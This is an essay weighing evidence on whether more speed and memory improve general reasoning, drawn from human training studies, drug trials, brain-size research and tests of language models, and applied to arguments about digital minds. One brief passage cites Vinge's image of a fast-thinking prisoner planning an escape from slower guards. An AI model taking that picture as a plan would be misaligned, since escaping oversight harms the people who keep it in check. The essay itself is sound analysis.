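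Clark and colleagues chose speed training as a comparison because earlier research had found that it raised scores on speed tests but not on tests of working memory, impulse control or nonverbal reasoning. That earlier finding is stronger evidence than their own against the idea that faster processing improves general problem-solving, because the people trained in the earlier research did become faster on tests other than the training tasks.

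### Speed training in older adults

ACTIVE, the largest American trial of cognitive training, had similar results. It enrolled 2,802 people aged 65 and over in 1998 and 1999 and randomly assigned them to training in speed, memory or reasoning, or to no training. Each course had up to ten sessions of 60 to 75 minutes over five to six weeks. The memory group learned techniques for remembering words and stories, and the reasoning group learned to find the pattern in a series.

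*Cognitive speed training over weeks may delay the diagnosis of dementia* (2026), an announcement from the US National Institutes of Health, describes the speed exercise. Trainees first had to identify which of two objects had flashed up in the centre of a screen, and the flashes became shorter as they improved. Next, they also had to spot a second object towards the edge of the screen, whose position later varied. Michigan Public (2026) quotes a comment that anyone could do the task if they had all day to look at the picture. So the exercise trains people to take in a scene quickly while dividing their attention, rather than to solve problems they otherwise couldn't.

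Immediately after training, 87% of the speed group had reliably improved at speed, 74% of the reasoning group at reasoning, and 26% of the memory group at memory (Coe, Miller and colleagues, 2026, *Impact of cognitive training on claims-based diagnosed dementia over 20 years*). Speed and reasoning training still had an effect on the trained ability ten years later. *Alzheimer's disease prevention* also reports that each group's cognitive benefits were in the ability it had practised. Gross, Rebok and Boot (2019), in *Novel Findings Two Decades Following Cognitive Training*, write that cognitive training in general usually doesn't carry over to untrained abilities or everyday functioning.

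ACTIVE produced some signs of wider benefits. After ten years, people in all three trained groups reported less difficulty with everyday activities than the untrained group. But these were self-reports from people who knew they had been trained, and whose sessions had included discussions of how the training might help in daily life. The driving evidence is more specific to speed training. Speed-trained participants caused fewer collisions over the following six years, and those who attended more follow-up sessions kept driving more regularly. Other kinds of training also helped people keep driving, although speed training tended to help more. Speed training could help driving even without improving reasoning, because other road users set the pace and a driver who sees a hazard sooner has longer to brake.

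### Fewer dementia diagnoses

In 2026 the ACTIVE trial made news because one group of speed-trained participants had fewer dementia diagnoses over 20 years. Coe and colleagues looked up 2,021 of the original participants in the records of Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people. They left out most of the others because their private Medicare plans had incomplete records.

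The main measure was a hazard ratio, which compares the rates at which trained and untrained people still without a diagnosis receive one. A ratio of 0.75 means the rate was 25% lower in the trained group. Some participants had also attended up to eight booster sessions, split between the first and third years after training.

| Group | Diagnosed with dementia | Hazard ratio (margin of error) |
|---|---|---|
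| No training | 239 of 491 (49%) | – |
| Memory training, everyone | 231 of 516 (45%) | 0.85 (0.70–1.02) |
| Reasoning training, everyone | 223 of 502 (44%) | 0.88 (0.73–1.07) |
| Speed training, everyone | 223 of 512 (44%) | 0.87 (0.72–1.05) |
| Memory training with boosters | 123 of 271 (45%) | 0.86 (0.68–1.07) |
| Reasoning training with boosters | 119 of 264 (45%) | 0.83 (0.66–1.04) |
| Speed training with boosters | 105 of 264 (40%) | 0.75 (0.59–0.95) |
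| Speed training without boosters | 92 of 201 (46%) | 1.01 (0.81–1.27) |

Only speed training with boosters had a statistically significant effect, but this does not clearly show that speed training is better than the other two courses. The three courses had almost identical ratios overall, and chance could explain the difference between the ratios for reasoning and speed training with boosters. Coe and colleagues compared six subgroups with the untrained group, three with boosters and three without. If no training had any effect, at least one of six independent comparisons would produce a result this strong about one time in ten.

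The comparison is also biased towards showing a benefit. Only people who had completed at least eight of the ten original sessions could get boosters, whereas the untrained group included people who would have dropped out of training. Dropping out seems to go with higher risk, since 52% of those who attended too few sessions later received a diagnosis. Among people who completed the speed training, the researchers assigned boosters at random, so it is fairer to compare those who got boosters with those who did not. This gives a ratio of 0.81, with a margin of error from 0.66 to 1.00, which is borderline.

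An earlier ten-year analysis had also found fewer cases of dementia after speed training, with a ratio of 0.71 (margin of error 0.50 to 0.998), according to *A Workshop on Cognitive Aging and Impairment in the 9/11-Exposed Population*. This gave the researchers a reason to expect an effect from speed training in particular. But their preregistered analysis plan did not mention boosters, an omission that Coe and colleagues call an oversight, and one of the co-authors owns stock in the company that sells the training software. A new trial of about 7,500 people, described by Michigan Public, should give a clearer answer. Participants are asked to complete 45 sessions over several years.

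Even if the effect is real, it may not come from speed. The speed exercise also trained divided attention, and it was the only one of the three that became harder as the person improved. Coe and colleagues suggest that either feature could matter.

Fewer diagnoses also do not show better problem solving. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Cognitive Speed Training Linked to Lower Dementia Incidence Up To 20 Years* (2026) describes dementia as a decline in thinking that leaves a person unable to manage daily life alone. Someone can avoid or postpone such a decline without becoming better at unfamiliar problems than they were at 65. A diagnosis also depends on whether the person sees a doctor and whether relatives notice a change. The reasoning group's results suggest that reasoning can improve without diagnoses falling, because its members were still better at reasoning after ten years but did not have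 significantly fewer diagnoses after 20.

### Chess players on stimulants

Chess is a better test of what extra thinking time can do, because a player who spends longer on a move can examine more sequences of moves. Franke, Gränsmark and colleagues (2017), in *Methylphenidate, modafinil, and caffeine for cognitive enhancement in chess*, gave 39 male players each of these three stimulants and a placebo on different days. Methylphenidate is the drug in Ritalin, and doctors prescribe modafinil for excessive sleepiness. The players did not know what they had taken, and each time they played 20 games against a computer program that matched their strength, with 15 minutes per game for their own moves.

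All three drugs made the chess players slower. They averaged 9 minutes 13 seconds per game on the drugs and 7 minutes 17 seconds on the placebo, according to Learning and the Brain's *This is Your Chess on Ritalin*, and they lost more games by running out of time. Across all games, the drugs did not improve their results. When the researchers excluded games lost on time, results were 15% better with modafinil and 13% better with methylphenidate, according to Chess Daily News' *Even Chess Leagues Have to Deal With Performance-Enhancing Drugs*.

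Franke and colleagues suggest that the drugs made players more able or willing to keep thinking, rather than improving their thinking per minute. If so, the players had the same minds but used them for longer, and the experiment can be used to estimate the effect of a faster mind. A player whose whole mind ran 27% faster could do those 9 minutes 13 seconds of thinking in the usual 7 minutes 17 seconds, and so benefit from longer thought without losing more games on time.

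The 13% and 15% are uncertain estimates of this benefit. Games that players lose on time are probably harder than average, and the drugs produced more of them, so leaving them out may remove more of the hard games from the drug results than from the placebo results. The drugs may also have done more than lengthen thinking. In a comment accompanying ECNP's *Cognitive enhancing drugs can improve chess play*, the psychopharmacologist David Nutt said that stimulants reduce the effects of fatigue on attention. A less tired player might choose better moves even in the same amount of time. But the drugs are unlikely to raise general ability. *Cognitive enhancement effects of stimulants*, another randomised trial of the same three substances, found only a few rather small benefits, limited to particular kinds of task.

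### Unfinished and unsolvable problems

A low score on a timed reasoning test can mean that someone ran out of time or that they could not solve the problems. Extra time helps only in the first case. For example, Maria and Paul might both score 15 on a 30-minute test with 30 problems in order of difficulty. Maria takes two minutes per problem and runs out of time, though she could solve the first 27. Paul takes one minute per problem but cannot solve any beyond the first 15, however long he has.

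| | Score in 30 minutes | Score in 60 minutes, or at double speed |
|---|---|---|
| Maria | 15 | 27 |
| Paul | 15 | 15 |

Maria and Paul get the same score on the ordinary test, although doubling the speed of their minds would nearly double Maria's score and leave Paul's unchanged. Multiple choice makes this difference harder to detect, because extra time also allows more guesses. With eight options per problem, someone who has time to guess at 16 more problems will get two of them right on average without solving any.

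People also seem to differ in how much they gain from extra time. In the experiment Chuderski describes, reasoning scores overlapped much less with working memory when people had almost unlimited time. Adding the same number of points to everyone's score would not have changed the overlap, so the extra time must have helped some people more than others or changed which abilities the test measured.

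Duncan's divided matrix problems show that many people have difficulties like Paul's. Even with unlimited time, the adults with low fluid intelligence needed someone to split the problems for them, so running their minds faster would probably not have helped much either.

Some problems fall between these cases because a person could solve them eventually, but not in a reasonable time. Suppose a puzzle has a series of yes-or-no choices, and the only method someone knows is to try every combination. Each extra choice doubles the number of combinations. At one combination per second, the person can try all 1,024 combinations of ten choices within 20 minutes. Doubling their speed would let them handle eleven choices in the same time, and making them a thousand times faster would let them handle 20. Noticing that ten of those 20 choices make no difference would save about as much time as the thousandfold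 increase in speed.

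## The argument from the hardware advantages of digital minds

People have few ways to add memory or speed, and the available ones add little. Someone who runs a digital mind can buy a bigger computer. Several writers on AI think this difference could let the ability of digital minds rise very fast. Their reasoning comes down to three premises:

1. Digital minds can add speed and memory cheaply (the hardware premise).
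2. More speed and memory raise general problem-solving ability (the ability premise).
3. Greater ability helps a mind get still more speed and memory (the feedback premise).

Each gain would then help produce the next. The total rise in ability would depend on the size of each gain, because successive gains that shrink quickly add up to little.

Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, comes close to stating the whole argument. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses similar advantages in *Superintelligence* (2014), and AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces the relevant pages. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give their view of the speed of superhuman AI in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Genewein and colleagues,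 researchers at Google DeepMind, are the most cautious of the four about what extra hardware would achieve.

| | Hardware premise | Ability premise | Feedback premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sotala | True if hardware keeps improving | Possible, judging by brain size | Possible, until some bottleneck |
| Bostrom | True by many orders of magnitude | A larger working memory might help | A fast mind could eventually build a better one |
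| Yudkowsky and Soares | Machines could think 10,000 times faster | Better thinking is a further advantage, separate from speed | Small advantages can compound very quickly |
| Genewein and colleagues | True, and the gap keeps widening | More computation needs good search methods | Could explode or fizzle out |

All four are more confident about the hardware than about how it would affect general ability. Genewein and colleagues list processing speed and working memory among six advantages that grow with more computing power. But they write that running more copies of a system would not make any single copy more intelligent, and that in practice better AI needs new ideas as well as more computation.

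### How cheap the hardware is

Sotala starts from the smallest computer that gives a digital mind about the processing power and memory of a human brain. Anything beyond that is a hardware advantage. Some of the extra hardware could speed up each step of the mind's thinking. A mind that was 10% faster would gain more than a month of thinking time every year, and Sotala thinks it would outcompete any otherwise equal mind.

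Other hardware adds parallel power, with many processors working at once. The time this saves depends on how much of the work they can divide. By Amdahl's law,

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

where f is the share of the work that n processors can divide among themselves. If f is 90%, a thousand processors finish only about ten times sooner than one, because the other 10% takes as long as before. Sotala therefore suggests that parallel power might help in another way, by letting a mind follow more trains of thought at once and weigh more considerations in each decision. He compares this to a larger working memory.

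The possible gains in speed look enormous. Bostrom puts the peak rate of a neuron at about 200 signals a second and that of a modern processor at about 2 billion steps, a ratio of ten million. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for a neuron's signal being more complicated than one step of a transistor. If a transistor switches a billion times a second, a neuron fires a hundred times, and each firing takes a thousand switches in a row to reproduce, a machine could still think

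1,000,000,000 / (100 × 1,000) = 10,000 times faster.

Yudkowsky and Soares offer this to illustrate what physics allows, not as a forecast. It covers only how a signal is passed on, and they admit that nobody knows how many transistors it takes to work out whether a neuron should fire. A real machine also has to move data between its memory and its processors, and Genewein and colleagues expect this to take up a growing share of the time as AI systems get larger. But the hardware premise does not depend on a speedup of 10,000 times, since a tenfold speedup would already far exceed anything training or drugs have done for people.

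Computing is also getting cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing and better algorithms cut the computing a task needs to about a third. They round the combined effect down to a fourfold fall in cost per year, so work costing $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. With the hardware improvement alone, it would cost about $88 million. Most of the fourfold yearly fall therefore depends on discovering better algorithms.

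Working memory is harder to increase by adding hardware than speed or storage. Bostrom warns against comparing the four or five items a person can keep in mind with a computer's memory chips, because they are different kinds of thing. He still thinks it clear that digital minds could have larger working memories, and that they might then immediately grasp relationships that people have to work through step by step. But whether a mind with more memory chips considers more things together depends on how its software uses them.

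### Speed, numbers and quality

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, summarises his three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds and is best at work that divides into parts. A quality superintelligence need not be faster than people at anything, but it can do intellectual work that they cannot do in practice, much as people can do work that other animals cannot.

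Better hardware leads directly to the speed form, and enough copies of a mind might produce the collective form. In the guide's example, someone running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one person would. However, members of a group may know different things, an advantage that copies of a single mind would at first lack.

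Neither form has to involve better thinking. A speed superintelligence will solve more problems before a deadline, which is a real gain in general ability, but it could still fail at any problem a person couldn't solve in centuries of trying. Bostrom answers that each form could eventually create the others. A fast mind that was no better at thinking than a human researcher could spend thousands of subjective years designing one that was. Hardware would then lead to better thinking only through research, and only if the fast mind could already do that research.

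### The fast-running dog

The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the best-known illustration of why speed may not be enough. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), he imagines running a dog's mind at very high speed and asks: "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He calls a human-level mind that only thinks faster weakly superhuman. Strong superhumanity would involve more than speed, though he finds it hard to describe.

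Vinge thought weak superhumanity could be dangerous. Speed can make a mind powerful without enabling it to understand anything new. For example, a prisoner who thought a million times faster than the guards would have almost two years to plan an escape for every minute that passed for them.

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the AI researcher Toby Walsh argues against runaway growth in machine intelligence by noting that a faster dog would still be unlikely to play chess. He still expects AI to surpass people, and accepts that faster computers help by letting systems learn from more data. But he argues that human intelligence also depends on years of experience and training, which a higher clock speed may not replace.

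Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replies that nobody has tried the experiment. He argues that a dog might learn to play decent chess with thousands of years of lessons, since animals have learned some sign language and simple arithmetic, and people with severe learning disabilities have acquired complex skills through new teaching methods and longer training. He answers the objection that a dog lacks the necessary brain structures by citing people who have lived nearly normal lives with much of their brain missing, which suggests that brain tissue is more flexible than it looks. He adds that IQ tests have time limits, so a faster mind would score higher.

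The appeal to IQ tests is weak, because extra speed raises a timed score only for someone who would have solved more problems with more time. The medical evidence is weak too. The French civil servant Yampolskiy cites had a greatly enlarged fluid-filled space in his head and an IQ of 75. He held a job and raised a family, but his case does not suggest that any large enough mass of brain tissue can learn anything. Yampolskiy makes a stronger point when he says that the dog argument will remain speculation until somebody can simulate a dog.

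Even if Walsh is right about dogs, the example shows only that speed doesn't help every mind with every problem. The digital minds in the hardware argument start at about human level. A person with a thousand years could write down partial results, learn other people's methods and return to a problem from a new direction, none of which a dog can do. But people have milder limits of the same kind. Many of the adults in John Duncan's matrix experiments failed even with unlimited time, but succeeded once somebody divided the problem for them. Vinge's dog also has no more memory than an ordinary one, so the example doesn't show what a larger memory would do.

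### Thinking faster than the world

A mind gets faster only relative to something else. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) argues that if a mind and everything it interacts with sped up by the same factor, the mind would behave exactly as before and could not detect the change without an outside clock. A simulated city of emulated people running at a thousand times normal speed would go through a thousand years of history in one of our years, but its inhabitants would reason no better than before.

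If a mind speeds up but the world around it doesn't, it can think longer about each thing it observes, and Hutter expects its decisions to improve. From its point of view, it also has to wait longer for new information. If it runs at a thousand times human speed, the ten seconds a person takes to answer a question will seem like almost three hours. The mind can use that time to analyse what it already knows, but a fixed amount of information supports only so much analysis, so it will eventually need more.

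If only the surroundings speed up, a mind has more information for each decision but less time to think, as when someone's slow colleagues start replying immediately. Hutter argues that this can also improve decisions, until the mind can no longer process everything it receives.

Hutter adds that extra computing leads to better decisions only if a mind's methods make good use of it. Some programs keep improving their answer for as long as they run, but others stop well short of the best answer, especially when the task involves learning. At noughts and crosses, a player who already knows a perfect strategy gains nothing from more thought. In chess there is still room to improve, but Genewein and colleagues note that brute-force search fails and that strong programs rely on good judgement about which moves to examine. Hutter writes that "humans are not faster but more intelligent than dogs,"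 and he doubts that speed explains the large differences between minds in nature.

The ability premise therefore needs a condition. More speed helps a mind that has thinking left to do, enough information to work with, and a method that gets closer to the answer with each step.

### Whether the human results carry over

The best-studied attempts to improve people's memory and speed brought little or no general gain. This looks like evidence against the ability premise, and it would be strong evidence if training a person were much like upgrading a computer.

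Some of the improvement from training carried over to different memory tasks, which is the best reply to the objection that training may only have taught people tricks without enlarging their working memory. In the studies of healthy adults that Rodas and colleagues pooled, scores on those other tasks rose by 0.18 standard deviations, while reasoning hardly changed.

A gain of 0.18 is very small, though. Suppose people can hold four items in mind on average, with a standard deviation of one item. The training then added less than a fifth of an item. A digital mind with twice the human capacity would have four more items, or a lead of four standard deviations. Extending the pooled results to that size in a straight line gives these figures:

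| | Gain in reasoning per standard deviation of memory | Gain from doubling memory |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | 0.007 / 0.18 = 0.04 | 0.16 standard deviations, or 2 IQ points |
| Top of the margin of error | 0.118 / 0.18 = 0.66 | 2.6 standard deviations, or 39 IQ points |

At the bottom of the margin of error, doubling memory would mean a large loss of reasoning ability. The same experiments are therefore compatible with a doubling that does nothing and with one that turns an average reasoner into an exceptional one. The relationship between memory and reasoning may also not be linear. If a problem requires holding six items in memory, increasing capacity from four items to 4.2 doesn't help, but increasing it to eight could make the problem solvable. However, gains can also level off once memory is no longer the limit.

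Another reason to discount the human results is that a brain develops around the capacity it has. An adult has spent decades learning to reason with about four items, and might need years to form habits that use eight. Children should adapt more easily, which fits the delayed gain of the first-graders in Mainz. But the German teenagers who practised for two years also had plenty of time to adapt, and they showed no clear gain.

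Reasoning tests can also miss benefits that accumulate. A mind with better memory might do no better on an isolated matrix puzzle but still learn more from every book and every failed attempt, until it was far ahead on most real problems. This is quite plausible, but defending the ability premise this way means accepting a slower gain, because learning takes time and requires something to learn from.

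The human experiments are good evidence that a little more working memory doesn't immediately make an existing mind a clearly better reasoner, but they are weak evidence about a much larger addition to a mind that can reorganise itself. The correlation of about 0.7 between working memory and reasoning, one of the main reasons for believing the ability premise, also comes from people. If people are too unlike computers for the training results to count against the premise, the correlation shouldn't count for much in its favour either.

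### Brain size

Sotala takes evidence about brain size to suggest that more parallel processing power could make a mind generally more intelligent. A larger brain has more cells working in parallel, and brain size seems to correlate with intelligence among rats, among people and across species.

The correlation between brain size and intelligence in people is smaller than it seemed when Sotala wrote. He cited Michael McDaniel's 2005 meta-analysis, which found a correlation of 0.33. Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues pooled 88 studies in 2015 and found 0.24. In 2019, Gideon Nave and colleagues used brain scans of more than 13,000 people in Britain and found 0.19 for fluid intelligence. On the two later estimates, brain size accounts for only about 4% to 6% of the variation in intelligence.

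Some of the link between brain size and test scores could come from differences between families. Children in richer homes may eat better, which could help their brains grow, and may go to better schools, which could raise their scores. Siblings share most of these conditions, so James Lee and colleagues compared them in a 2019 study of about a thousand people. The sibling with the larger brain still tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.18. In a second sample, which used head circumference, the correlation was 0.19. Earlier sibling studies had not found this link, but each had fewer than 100 participants.

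This makes a causal effect of brain size more likely, though an illness in infancy could still affect both the brain and the test scores of one sibling. If the whole correlation is causal, a brain one standard deviation larger, or roughly 10%, adds

0.18 × 15 = 2.7 IQ points.

Brain size alone does not determine general intelligence. Men's brains are on average about a tenth larger than women's, without a corresponding difference in general intelligence.

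Comparisons between species show larger differences and are harder to interpret. Bostrom notes that human brains are about three and a half times the size of chimpanzee brains and that humans have achieved vastly more, but by his own figures a sperm whale's brain is five times the size of a human's. A 2007 study that Sotala cites found that, among primates, overall brain size predicts mental ability better than brain size relative to the body does. But evolution changed the wiring of primate brains along with their size, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of extra capacity from that of better organisation.

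Breeding experiments come closer to changing brain size alone. Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues bred guppies for large or small brains, and within two generations the two lines differed in brain size by about 9%. In 2013 they reported that large-brained females were better at learning to tell different numbers of symbols apart. This is some evidence that a bigger brain can cause better learning, though it comes from a single kind of task. The large-brained fish also had smaller guts and fewer offspring, which matters for the hardware argument. If animals have small brains partly because large ones take so many resources to grow and feed, then a mind that runs on cheap hardware could benefit from increases in size that evolution didn't produce.

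Biologists have also raised memory directly. In 1999 Joe Tsien's group at Princeton gave mice an extra gene that made them produce more of one part of the NMDA receptor, a molecule that helps brain cells strengthen their connections during learning. The mice recognised familiar objects for longer, learned more quickly to fear a place or a sound that came with an electric shock, and found a hidden platform in a pool sooner. Unlike n-back practice in people, this was a biological change that could improve many kinds of learning, and it did. But these tasks all test learning or memory, so they don't show that the mice became better at solving unfamiliar problems.

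### Communication and abstraction

Extra capacity could conceivably make a mind worse at abstraction. The machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence argues that human thought owes much of its character to a limit on how fast people can communicate. In *Living Together* (2017), he divides a mind's computing power by its communication rate and calls the result its embodiment factor.

| | Desktop computer | Human |
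|---|---|---|
| Computing power, in operations per second | 10 billion | about a billion billion |
| Communication, in bits per second | 1 billion | 100 |
| Embodiment factor | 10 | 10,000,000,000,000,000 |

People can communicate almost nothing of what their brains compute, so each person has to keep a model of the world and of other people and use it to choose a few words. Lawrence describes a man who comes home to find his partner silent on the sofa and goes to the kitchen to make her favourite hot drink. When she hears the kettle, she bursts into tears because she understands that he knows her mother has died. The sound is enough to tell her this because each has a detailed model of the other. In an earlier post, *machine learning futures 6* (2016), Lawrence suggests that people became intelligent largely because they needed to model one another.

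Genewein and colleagues describe Lawrence's view that a digital mind that can exchange huge amounts of raw data may not need to compress what it knows into simple concepts, and so may never become good at it. More bandwidth would then bring more information but less of the abstraction that helps with unfamiliar problems.

The argument is speculative. Lawrence's figure for the brain is an estimate of the computing power needed to simulate one, and operations and bits are different units. The ratio also isn't fixed for a given machine. If an engineer limited the desktop computer in the table to 100 bits per second, its ratio would rise from 10 to 100 million, so engineers could add a bottleneck if they thought it was useful. The argument is also about communication, and a mind could have a large memory but a slow connection. Genewein and colleagues also observe that AI systems trained on human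 writing seem able to reason with human concepts, although they may have inherited those concepts without being able to form their own.

They call that possibility the abstraction barrier. They argue that an AI system trained only on what people knew before Newton would probably not arrive at general relativity, because it would lack concepts such as universal gravitation. If today's systems have the same limitation, extra speed and memory would help them combine existing ideas much faster but wouldn't supply new ones. Such combinations can still achieve a lot. AI has already proved new mathematics, including a result about the equations of fluid flow. These successes don't settle whether the barrier exists, because a proof can be new without containing a new concept.

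### Copied brains and trained networks

The strength of the hardware argument depends on the kind of digital mind. An emulated brain is a software copy of a particular person's brain. Running it faster is simple in principle, and findings on how people perform with more time apply to it directly.

Giving an emulated brain a larger working memory is much harder, because the brain has no separate memory unit that an engineer could replace. Bostrom suggests adding neurons to one area of the emulation and observing the effect, which would be far easier than doing so in living tissue. Sotala imagines a mind testing changes on thousands or millions of copies of itself and keeping the ones that work. He also warns that the benefit of parallel computing power depends on how easy minds are to understand and modify, and that copied brains may be harder to understand and modify than AI. Even a successful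 change might do little at first, because the emulated person would still have habits formed with the old capacity. A sped-up emulation could fit years of learning new habits into a short time, but only if whatever it learned from ran at the same speed.

A trained network, such as a modern language model, gets its abilities by adjusting a vast number of connections as it learns from examples. Its developers can build a version with more capacity and train it from the beginning, so that its methods develop to suit the new size. This avoids the problem of adding capacity to an adult brain that has already settled into its habits. But besides the extra hardware, training requires data and a great deal of computation, and it produces a new system rather than an upgrade of the old one. Without retraining, extra hardware can still run the old network faster, let it work for longer or run more copies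 of it.

Those copies may be enough for some purposes. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions of human-level systems, each running much faster than a person, would together amount to superintelligence, even if none of them was a genius. The group would be more capable because it divided its labour, as people already do. Researchers can test whether more memory or computing time makes a single system better at unfamiliar problems more easily in a neural network than in a brain, because they can change only the network's memory or only its computing time and give it the same problems again.

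## Giving AI systems more memory

A language model has several kinds of memory, and engineers can enlarge each separately. The model's general knowledge is in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The text of the current task is in its context window, which developers measure in tokens, pieces of text about the length of a short word. Developers can also connect the model to a searchable store, and software copies relevant passages from the store into the window. An agent, a model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps, can write notes and read them later.

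| Kind of memory | Closest human equivalent | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | General knowledge | They normally stay fixed after training |
| Context window | Working memory | It holds far more, and nothing in it fades |
| Searchable store | A library | Software often chooses what to fetch |
| An agent's notes | A notebook | The agent may remember nothing else of its earlier work |

People can keep about four items in mind, while the context window of OpenAI's GPT-5 holds 272,000 tokens, or several novels. Yet language models haven't overtaken people at every task that depends on holding things in mind. Besides holding information, a model has to pick out the right items and use them, and a bigger window can make that harder.

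### The same problem in a longer input

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, inserted up to 30,000 tokens of irrelevant text between the facts at the beginning of a problem and the question at the end. With the most filler, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model with an advertised window of 128,000 tokens, could still recite 970 of 1,000 exam questions word for word, about as many as with none. But its accuracy on those questions fell by 24%.

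The essays used as filler might have distracted the model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank spaces. In one example, x1 was 100, x2 equaled x1, and x3 was x2 plus 46. With 25,000 spaces before the question, a model calculated that x2 was 100, then wrote that it could not find x3 because x2 was unknown.

Finally, they blocked the models from attending to the filler at all, so that only the distance between facts and question had changed. Accuracy still fell:

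| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, no filler | Llama, 30,000 tokens | Mistral 7B, no filler | Mistral, 30,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 3 of 50 listed numbers | 97% | 47% | 66% | 32% |
| School maths problems | 86% | 67% | 65% | 49% |
| Exam questions in many subjects | 63% | 42% | 54% | 42% |
| Writing short programs | 57% | 7% | 35% | 27% |

Mistral was close to the limit of its 32,000-token window, but Llama was using less than a quarter of its own. Du and colleagues link the losses to training, which may bias a model against facts far from the question. If so, better training could reduce the losses.

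Larger commercial models lost much less accuracy. With 30,000 blank spaces, GPT-4o fell from 88% to 81% on the maths problems and by about 3 points or less on the other tasks. Gemini 2.0 improved from 83% to 89% on the maths and lost up to 4 points elsewhere. Both are now well behind the best models of late 2026, which may lose even less. The experiment shows that a model can reason worse even when every fact it needs is in its window, but it doesn't show that this will happen to every model.

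The models in the experiment recited the facts in one run and solved the problems in another, which is a weakness because a model that can recite a fact when asked may still overlook it while working on something else. Du and colleagues found a simple remedy that works whether or not this happens. They had Mistral recite the relevant facts first, then solve the problem from the recital alone. With about 26,000 tokens of filler in the original prompt, its maths accuracy rose from 36% to 67% because it was solving the problem from a shorter text.

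A model's own reasoning also takes up space in the window. In a test from *RecaLLM* (2026), models had to solve a maths problem whose answer identified the entry to look up in a long list. They usually got the maths right, but at every length they then looked up the entry much less accurately than when they were told which one to find.

### The advertised window and the usable one

How much of its context window a model can use depends on the task. In a file of 1,000 entries, finding a particular entry requires the model to use only that one, counting the entries of a certain type requires it to use all 1,000, and comparing every pair requires 499,500 comparisons.

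In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) tested GPT-5 on three types of task. They note that leading models can reliably find a single phrase in more than a million tokens. When GPT-5 had to classify almost every line of the input and combine the results, it scored 44% at 131,000 tokens, about half its context window. When it had to compare pairs of lines, it scored 0.1 out of 100 at only 32,000 tokens. A developer who tested GPT-5 only on finding a hidden phrase would greatly overestimate how much text it could reason about.

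### Working memory tests for language models

Researchers have also tested language models on the n-back task. *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT* (2023) proposed that language models, like people, have a limited working memory. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024) objected that a model can also score low because it is using the wrong n. Weak models made errors consistent with using a different n, and middling ones started correctly but drifted to a different n as their mistakes accumulated.

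Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, dealt with much of this problem by giving 15 open models three solved examples and showing them the correct answers to all earlier steps. The models still got worse as n increased. Their median score for telling matches from non-matches, where guessing scores 0, was 2.57 at 1-back, 0.91 at 4-back and 0.52 at 6-back. As people typically do, the models also mistook letters from nearby steps for matches. At 2-back, they accepted 79% of the letters that had appeared one or three steps earlier, compared with 4% of other wrong letters.

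Every letter stays in the window, so the models cannot have lost any. Gong examined their internal activity and found that when they missed a match, their attention was usually on the right letter. When they wrongly accepted a letter from one or three steps back, a simple classifier could nearly always detect the wrong position from that activity. So the models had the information but did not use it. Sharpening their attention raised the median score by only 0.05, while partly erasing the identity of the other letters raised it by 0.60. With this erasure, the largest model did better at 3-back (3.38) than it normally did at 2-back (2.42). This shows that the models were limited by interference rather than storage, but the method is not a usable upgrade because the experimenter had to specify which letter to spare.

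Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, found the same kind of limit with a task that people find easy. If a patient's blood pressure is 120 on arrival, 128 ten minutes later and 125 on leaving, the latest reading is 125. Wang and Sun gave models up to 46 such lists mixed together, with up to 400 entries each, and asked for the last entry in each list. Accuracy fell steadily each time the number of entries roughly doubled, mostly because the models gave earlier entries instead. It also fell when the total length of the input stayed the same. Telling the models to ignore the old entries hardly helped, though such instructions do help people. The harm from old information also levels off in people. Models with more parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights) were better at resisting interference from old entries, but having a longer context window didn't help.

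This evidence doesn't establish that working memory limits reasoning in language models. Gong, and Wang and Sun, measured memory but not reasoning. Larger models also tend to reason better, so size could cause both abilities to improve.

### Memory and speed as parts of a definition

Hendrycks and colleagues tested memory, speed and reasoning in the same two models. In their definition of artificial general intelligence, each component is worth 10 points out of 100, and full marks mean performing at the level of a well-educated adult.

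| Component | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| All ten components | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 gained seven points for reasoning but none for speed or long-term memory. Its two extra points for working memory came from tasks with images or with several kinds of input. Both models already had full marks for working memory with text, where the tasks include reversing a short list of numbers. Reasoning can therefore improve a great deal without higher scores for speed, long-term memory or working memory with text. Better memory may still have helped, because the text tasks were too easy to register any improvement, and GPT-5's better handling of long documents counted towards its reading score instead.

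The zeros for storage mean that neither model could learn something in one session and reliably remember it later. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a large context window can hide this. A programmer can paste a whole codebase and last week's discussion into the window, and the model will seem to remember the project. But it has to process all that text again each time, which takes a lot of computation, and the method fails once a task builds up weeks of material. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". Connecting a model to a search engine is another, because it can conceal how unreliably the model recalls what it learned in training. They suggest that real long-term memory might need a part of the model that keeps adjusting its weights to new experience.

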